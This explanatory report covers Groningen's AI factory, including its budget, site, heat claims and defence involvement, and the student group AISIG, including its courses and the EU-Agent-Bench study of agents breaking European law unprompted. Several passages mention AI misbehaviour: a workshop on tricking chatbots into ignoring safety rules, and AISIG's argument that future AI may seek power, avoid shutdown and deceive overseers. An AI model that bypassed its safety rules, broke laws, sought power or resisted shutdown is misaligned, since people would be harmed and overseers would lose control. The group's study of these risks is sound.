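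The budget was tight for 2,000 GPUs from the beginning. The €64.1 million works out to about €32,000 per GPU, which also has to pay for each GPU's share of the network, storage, installation and six years of maintenance. Axel Berg, who leads the tenders at SURF, said in August 2026 that the computer would be smaller than intended because strong demand for processors, memory and storage had made components much more expensive, according to OOG Groningen's *Supercomputer voor AI-fabriek wordt kleiner dan verwacht* (2026).

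How much smaller depends on the price rise. With a fixed budget, the number of components that SURF and EuroHPC JU can afford changes as follows:

new number ÷ old number = 1 ÷ (1 + price rise)

If components became 25% more expensive, the same money would buy 20% fewer (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8), or 1,600 GPUs instead of 2,000. If they became 50% more expensive, it would buy about 1,330. These percentages are only illustrations, and the calculation applies only to the part of the contract that pays for components. Computing power would not necessarily fall in the same proportion, because newer GPUs can do more than those originally planned.

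The Dutch budget is not small by the programme's standards. Bulgaria's new machine has an estimated value of €54.2 million, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of Discoverer++ AI Supercomputer* (2026). Milburn's *Bull announces AI infrastructure contract for Mimer AI Factory in Sweden* (2026) reports that Sweden signed a five-year contract for €30 million.

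### The tobacco factory and the Zernike Campus

In June 2025 the plan was to put the whole AI factory, including the supercomputer, in the former Niemeyer tobacco factory on Paterswoldseweg, which the city is turning into a hub for IT companies. By the end of October the consortium was looking for a separate site for the supercomputer, according to Campus Groningen's *Great news for Groningen and the region* (2025). The expertise centre did move into Niemeyer. In September 2026 SURF chose Eurofiber's existing data centre on the Zernike Campus for the supercomputer, over De Halm in Hoogkerk and a third, undisclosed site in the province.

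SURF gave sustainability as one of its reasons. The region had also made its funding conditional on the project causing no extra grid congestion and using no drinking or surface water. Eurofiber's promises closely match these conditions. According to IO+'s *Eurofiber to host AI facility in Groningen* (2026), the site will heat about 2,000 homes, use no water for cooling and put no additional strain on the grid. These are the company's own claims, but a rough calculation can test the one about heating.

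**Heat.** Suppose that a home needs about 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) of heat a year. Then 2,000 homes need

2,000 × 10 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 2.3 megawatts (MW)

on average. A computer with 2,000 GPUs might draw 2 to 3 MW, if each GPU and its share of the other equipment uses 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, and nearly all of that becomes heat. So the number of homes is plausible as an annual total. However, the computer produces about the same amount of heat all year, while homes need most of theirs in winter. In January the heating company WarmteStad will need other sources as well, and in July much of the heat will have nowhere to go unless the company can store it. That makes Eurofiber's other claim, that it will reuse virtually all the heat, harder to believe. A smaller computer will also heat fewer homes. Still, the data centre already supplies WarmteStad, which is a real advantage over a site where someone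 would first have to build the connection.

SURF says the data centre uses no drinking water or surface water, which is what the region asked for. This is slightly narrower than saying it uses no water at all. The claim is technically credible because the design allows for direct cooling, in which a liquid carries heat away from the processors. Such a system can reuse the same liquid, so it doesn't have to evaporate water as many cooling towers do. On hot days, when few homes need the heat, the operator will probably have to remove it with fans or other equipment that uses electricity.

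The grid claim is the hardest to assess. SURF argues that the computer will not add to congestion because the data centre is already connected, according to OOG Groningen's *Supercomputer voor AI-fabriek komt op Zernike Campus* (2026). But the computer will still draw a few megawatts that nobody draws there now. Other customers could lose out if Eurofiber needs a larger contract, though not if the load fits within the capacity it has already contracted. Eurofiber designed the site with the grid operator and plans to use batteries, which can lower its demand at busy hours but cannot reduce the total electricity the computer uses. A load of 2 or 3 MW is tiny compared with the 405 MW of data-centre capacity in Het Hogeland.

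### A first user and a director

Until the computer arrives, the expertise centre helps organisations apply for time on machines in other countries. KOWW was the first in the north to succeed. It is a knowledge centre on invasive water plants, based in the Drenthe village of Schipborg, and is developing a platform that recognises underwater plant species in drone images, so that water authorities can find and remove the harmful ones more cheaply. KOWW ran its first experiments on the University of Groningen's supercomputer but needed more computing power to train the system.

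EuroHPC JU's assessors rejected KOWW's first application because it contained too little technical information. Kuipers and others at the expertise centre then helped with a second one, which succeeded within two days, according to GIC's *Eerste Noordelijke organisatie profiteert al van Groningse AI-fabriek*. KOWW's technical partners now train the platform on a supercomputer in Bulgaria.

Groningen supplied the expertise KOWW lacked to write a convincing application for European computing time. KOWW had already applied once on its own, and applicants from any EU member state can apply, whether or not their country has an AI factory. GIC, a local news site, was therefore only partly right when it wrote that the platform could not have been developed without the AI factory.

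The organisation is still being set up. It has a supervisory board, chaired by Lukas Roffel, and Martijn Gribnau becomes general director on 11 January 2027. He led the Dutch bank de Volksbank from 2020 to 2024 and has worked for two American AI companies, most recently Quant, which makes AI agents for large businesses. According to GIC's *Martijn Gribnau wordt algemeen directeur AI-fabriek*, he wants to present a plan with a few clear goals within 100 days and to concentrate on small innovative companies that lack computing power or specialist knowledge. The result of the supercomputer tender is due the month he starts, so he will have little influence on the choice of machine.

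### What €200 million buys

The main argument for the project is digital sovereignty. Kuipers told the municipal council that Dutch dependence on American companies for generative AI was a risk to public values, national security and the country's future earnings. In their letter of April 2025, ministers wrote that 73% of foundation models, the large general models that other applications are built on, came from the United States. They argued that the Netherlands could fall back on its own technology if access to American models became impossible or undesirable.

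A publicly owned computer gives some protection, because no foreign company can end access to it or raise the price of using it. But the GPUs will almost certainly be American designs made in Asia, and Berg's announcement shows how exposed a public buyer is to that market. Foreign restrictions on chip exports could make a computer already running in Groningen hard to repair and harder to replace, though they would not take it away.

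The machine is also far too small to produce a Dutch rival to the leading chatbots, as the cabinet acknowledges. The cabinet wants the AI factory to produce specialised models in fields such as plant breeding, medicine and manufacturing. The EU has a separate programme for "AI gigafactories", much bigger and mostly private facilities intended to train the next generation of the largest models. The consultancy Ecorys, which studied a possible Dutch gigafactory for the government, found that no Dutch company was yet able to train such models. Civil servants who use an American chatbot will therefore probably still use one after 2028.

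The economic case for the AI factory relies on estimates of what AI in general might do. Both the April and the December letters cite a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. The municipal executive wrote that even an average productivity gain of 5 to 10% among smaller companies would be worth tens of millions of euros a year to the region. But most small companies will get their gains by subscribing to an existing model, and they don't need a supercomputer for that. The AI factory matters to companies that, like KOWW, have unusual data and want to train a model on it. Demand depends on how many such companies there are in Groningen and Drenthe, which can't be judged from a single successful applicant.

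The cabinet considered spending less, either by relying on the market and existing European machines or by buying a larger stake in AI factories abroad. It preferred a Dutch site because having the computer and its data nearby would do more to develop the country's AI sector. KOWW's experience doesn't fit this reasoning well, since its help came from Groningen and its computing power from Bulgaria. That suggests the €50 million for the expertise centre may do more for local companies than the €150 million for the machine. But a network of shared computers only works if enough countries pay for a machine, and researchers elsewhere in Europe will be able to use the Dutch one too.

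The case for a nearby computer is stronger for health research. The UMCG wants to use the AI factory to analyse data from Lifelines, a study that has followed 167,000 people for nearly twenty years, and find out why some of them develop a particular disease. It also hopes to predict from hospital data which treatment will work best for which patient. The tender calls for secure environments for processing sensitive data, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation & hardware and software maintenance of "NLAIF" AI-optimised supercomputer* (2026). The legal advantage of a Dutch site is limited, because European privacy law also applies in Bulgaria. But patients may be more willing to trust a computer that a Dutch research organisation runs in their own city.

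The hope is that the AI factory will attract companies to the region and keep graduates from leaving. Jouke de Vries, the university's president, expected "a tremendous boost for research, innovation, and talent development". The consortium must carry out an interim review in 2029, which the funders will commission and pay for. By then the computer should have been fully running for about a year, which is long enough to count users and check whether regional users get their 25%, but probably too short to notice any effect on the northern economy.

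The sharpest local criticism concerned the military. On 8 May 2025 Gijs Tuinman, the state secretary for defence, said in a radio interview that "AI is the future for developing weapon systems" and that his ministry was working to join the AI facility. Six days later Terence van Zoelen of the Party for the Animals, together with the Socialist Party, questioned the municipal executive, as recorded in Gemeenteraad Groningen's *Vragen voor het vragenuur van 14 mei 2025* (2025). They asked what the executive thought of using the facility to develop autonomous weapons, and whether military use would endanger the purpose of the Nij Begun money, which is to help Groningen move forward.

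At the time, this was a question about a remark on the radio. The Ministry of Defence has since become the second-largest contributor among the ministries, only €1 million behind Economic Affairs. The cabinet's examples are fairly mild, such as spotting the risk of cyberattacks sooner. Privacy-Web's *AI-fabriek Groningen krijgt Europese financiering* mentions systems for detection and analysis. But the cabinet did not rule out work on weapons in its letters of June, October and December 2025. Since the Dutch funders help decide how the national part of the computer is used, both the ministry and the region will have a say in this.

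## AI Safety Initiative Groningen: what the student group does

AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) is a student-run group that teaches and discusses the risks of AI. It does not seem to have taken a public position on the data centres or the AI factory. Its only visible link to the factory is through Samenwerking Noord, a member of the factory's consortium, whose AI magazine featured AISIG's co-director Alexander Müller as an "AI star of the North" in February 2026, according to his CV.

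### History and organisation

The group probably began in 2022. *AI Safety Initiative Groningen*, a listing in the online directory Populer, gives that year, and AISIG's *Courses* said in 2024 that the organisers had been teaching an introductory course for two years. AISIG's website does not name its founders or funders. Populer lists the group as a non-profit, which in the Netherlands usually means an association or a foundation, but AISIG does not state which. It must have some money, since its early courses were free and came with a book, and it paid for the food at a weekend event.

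In February 2026 Müller, a master's student in AI, counted about 20 team members and 300 community members. It is unclear how many of the 300 are active. By May 2026 AISIG had become the founding chapter of Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN), a national organisation that Müller directs, with chapters in Utrecht and Amsterdam. A SAIN workshop in Utrecht on 1 September, listed on allai.events, invited beginners to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules.

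AISIG tells applicants that its courses are not affiliated with the University of Groningen, though most of the people involved are students, and a member spoke at the anniversary of the university's AI degree programme. It has looser ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of whom regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers. AISIG has a page on the movement's forum, and Müller gave a workshop at the movement's Amsterdam conference in December 2025. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, a post about the first joint meetings of the Dutch groups around the start of 2024, calls these groups "EA-adjacent". None of this shows that the movement funds AISIG or that AISIG's members are effective altruists.

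### Courses, discussion groups and hackathons

People had to apply for AISIG's 2024–25 course, and the group selected participants for their commitment and for a mix of perspectives. The governance cohort spent extra time on regulation and case studies. The technical cohort had additional sessions on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing internally. Both cohorts used "AI Safety, Ethics, and Society", a curriculum from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety.

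Each week, students read for two to four hours and then joined a two-hour discussion led by a facilitator. The course ended with a project, on which the facilitators gave feedback, and a certificate. The course also included a question-and-answer session with people who work in the field.

The course is a fairly small commitment. AISIG's *Applications for our Technical and Governance AI Safety courses have opened* describes an earlier version that took about four hours a week for eight weeks, or about 32 hours in total. A Dutch study credit represents 28 hours of work, so the course took slightly more time than one of the 60 credits in a full year. A student can learn the main arguments in that time, but hardly enough to do research.

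AISIG started three groups in November 2024 for students who wanted to continue. According to AISIG's *Research & Discussion Groups*, they met every two weeks for about two hours in cafés and offices, and at least one expert or experienced student guided each group. One group studied interpretability and another governance and privacy. The third, "neuralignment", asked whether knowledge of the brain could help align AI with human values. The organisers hoped the groups would produce anything from blog posts to publications. Müller led the neuralignment group for a year, starting as a bachelor's student, although some members were doing PhDs. By May 2026, SAIN had a research hub that offered more senior help from four supervisors, ranging from researchers with a doctorate to assistant professors.

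AISIG also hosts hackathons, several of them with Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons. Teams spend a weekend on a small project and can win prizes of up to $1,000 or $2,000. At the forecasting hackathon in autumn 2025, participants could build a simple model of AI progress or write a short policy piece, and AISIG said some teams might continue their work in a fellowship at Apart. Other hackathons covered democracy, security and the internal workings of models. AISIG's talks have included one on surveillance at work and an online session with OpenAI about the future of humanity.

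### Testing whether AI agents obey European law

The most substantial research by members is on AI agents, language models that can act through tools such as a database or an email program. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such agents break European law when the user has asked for nothing illegal. All four authors, including Müller, gave AISIG as their affiliation. They presented the paper at a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Workshops are easier to get into than the conference itself, but presenting at one is still unusual for a student group.

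In each test, the agent can carry out a harmless request legally or illegally. To take an invented example, an agent told to send a newsletter might select only the customers who agreed to receive it, or everyone in the database. The researchers decided beforehand which choices would be illegal, citing the legislation, so a program could check what the agent did without relying on another language model's judgment. They wrote 60 requests, ten in each of six areas, including data protection, copyright and discrimination, and expanded them to 600 by automatic rewording. They ran every request ten times on each of seven models. A run scored 1 if all the agent's choices were legal and 0 otherwise.

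Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 55.3% of its runs legal, and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B did worst, with 38.1%. The authors give the gap as 27.4 percentage points, but by their own figures it is 17.2. Each of the two scores has a margin of error of about 9.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is

√(9.2² + 9.2²) ≈ 13 points.

The best model is therefore probably better than the worst, but new requests could easily change the order of the five in between. Adding the text of the relevant laws to Gemini's instructions made a negligible difference.

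A more serious problem is that the team discarded every run in which the agent did not use the required tool, which left only about 30% of the runs in the worst-affected area. The team attributes this to the rewording, which made the requests less clear. But an agent also doesn't use the tool when it declines a doubtful task or first asks whether the customers gave their consent. The test may therefore leave out some of the most law-abiding behaviour and make the models look worse than they are.

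Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the method now matters more than the scores. Like Verheij's method for checking legal reasoning, it works only where someone can write the rule down in advance. The agents mostly chose between fixed options, and the researchers looked only at their first response, whereas real agents have more freedom and take many steps.

Müller also co-authored papers on steering language models by changing their internal activations and on the inner workings of a chemistry model. The chemistry paper grew out of his bachelor's thesis, so it might well have been written without AISIG. He and two others proposed having several language models debate decisions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. His project for a university course gives some reason for caution about that idea, because when groups of five models discussed 1,000 moral dilemmas,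 their judgments moved further from human preferences.

Some of the group's work is meant for governments. Müller lists a collaboration with Westerkwartier, a municipality west of the city, on a framework for governing AI. In early 2026, five members also responded when the American standards institute NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, requested comments on the security of AI agents.

### Present harms or advanced AI

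AISIG has described its purpose in two ways. Its Effective Altruism Forum page, *AI Safety Initiative Groningen*, refers to "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". On its website, AISIG says it wants to raise awareness of "the full spectrum of existing and potential harms from AI". The wording probably differs because the forum page is older, since it still advertises the course that AISIG replaced in 2024. AISIG does not seem to have tailored its wording to each audience, because it also used the broader description in *Practicing Public Outreach*, which it posted on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about advanced AI.

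The two descriptions reflect a real disagreement. Some critics want to start from harm that people already suffer, such as discrimination by automated systems, surveillance and misinformation. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Loi, Angela Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch, calls for less attention to "longtermist abstractions". Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, so for them even a small chance of human extinction can outweigh most present problems. AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously, but believes that extreme positions about superintelligence lead to poor analysis and weaker governance. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, the Delft researcher Dobbe (2025) objects to a narrowly technical view of safety. He studies how algorithms affect public institutions and the people who depend on them.

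People who prioritise the risks of advanced AI usually reply that most present harms can be corrected once discovered, while losing control of a very capable system might be irreversible. AISIG argues roughly that future systems may be able to make sophisticated plans and act without supervision, and that they may seek power without being asked to, because having more resources and not being switched off would often help them achieve whatever goal they have. AISIG borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to reverse ocean acidification does so with a chemical reaction that uses up most of the oxygen in the air.

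The weakest step in the argument is from "this would help" to "the system will try it". Whether that follows depends on how single-mindedly the system pursues its goal, and the ocean example is based on the assumption that it does so single-mindedly. Other parts of the argument still hold up. AISIG still cites GPT-3.5 Turbo as a sign that AI might one day become a formidable hacker, a prospect that is far less speculative now than when the group wrote about it.

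A course on present harms needs to cover discrimination law, privacy, audits and liability, while a course on advanced AI needs to cover misalignment, interpretability and ways to keep control of a system that may be deceiving its overseers. AISIG wants to cover both, and argues that present harms can contribute to later catastrophes. That seems right for governance, since a state that can't hold a company to account for a biased algorithm is unlikely to manage it with a more powerful one. But in a 32-hour course, time spent on bias leaves less for misalignment. *EU-Agent-Bench* combines the two subjects by testing for ordinary legal violations with a method suited to studying misalignment, which is to observe what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

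Müller has written two articles titled *Why Care About AI Safety?* that show the difference in emphasis. The one for AISIG begins with fake news, surveillance and biased training data before turning to the future. His personal essay begins with artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental tasks. He argues that the brain produces intelligence and is not magic, so people will sooner or later build a machine that does the same, and that they have no idea how to handle it properly. The two articles are consistent, but the second gives a better idea of what worries him most.

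One article in AISIG's Substack newsletter, "A Future Beyond Labour", opens with Hannah Arendt's fear that people freed from work would no longer know what their freedom was for. Another, on AI and human rights, came out of a governance group meeting where a law student brought up the "law of the horse", the view that a new technology rarely needs its own branch of law because general rules already apply. The writers aim to publish an article a week, but Reletter's April 2026 listing, *AI Safety Initiative Groningen*, shows that the latest four appeared over about two months.

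AI Safety Amsterdam has a narrower mission, to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by advanced artificial intelligence". Students in Delft set up a similar initiative to help fellow students and academics reduce the risks of AI, according to Delta's *Humans of TU Delft*.

### What such groups achieve

Supporters of student AI safety groups usually argue that they bring people into a small field. *AI Safety University Groups*, an early Effective Altruism Forum post, argued from one semester's experience at several universities that a reading group can attract dozens of participants and make them more likely to work on AI safety.

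The evidence supports the first half of that claim. By Müller's count, SAIN's course has had more than 100 students in at least nine cohorts, and around the start of 2024 the Dutch groups together reported 162 completed courses. There is much less evidence about careers. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* gives the best recent figure, more than 15 members of an American group placed in AI safety roles in a year, though the group's organisers call that year an outlier. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh write that running their group in Vancouver first put some of its organisers in contact with AI safety communities around the world. AISIG does not seem to have published any figures on its members' careers.

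Nearly all of these numbers come from the organisers. *AI Safety University Organizing* asked groups at 11 universities to write about their experience, and seven did. Groups that are failing or whose last organiser has graduated are less likely to answer.

Self-selection is the bigger difficulty. Students who apply for a course on AI safety already care about it, and AISIG then picks the most committed. If four out of 20 participants later work in the field, but three would have done so anyway, the course made a difference to one person. A group with more suitable applicants than places could estimate the course's effect by drawing lots and comparing the careers of those who got in with those who did not. But it would need a lot of applicants. With 50 people on each side, and 20% of the participants entering the field against 10% of the others, the margin of error would be about 14 points,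 which is larger than the 10-point difference. SAIN could reduce the margin by pooling several years of applicants from its three cities.

The Dutch organisers complained in their post about a lack of jobs, practical projects and senior mentors for people who had finished a course. AISIG's discussion groups and SAIN's research hub offer projects and mentors but do not create jobs.

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* argues that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, organisers should concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. AISIG has always admitted undergraduates too. This is a poor strategy if the only aim is to produce researchers quickly, but it makes more sense if the group also wants future lawyers, civil servants and programmers to understand the subject, and the short forecasts are uncertain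 anyway.

Responding to a government consultation takes little effort, but the effect is hard to trace. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, organisers in Atlanta who had answered two American consultations recommended it as a way to involve students and spread ideas. The benefits they described were on campus rather than in policy, and the same may be true of AISIG's comment to NIST.

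Student groups also lose their organisers every few years, and Müller expects to finish his master's in July 2027. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, a former organiser at Oxford advises others to plan their succession early. The Dutch groups wanted to form working groups on their common problems in 2024, but after the second meeting they found that nobody had time. SAIN now has a director and three chapters, which should help.
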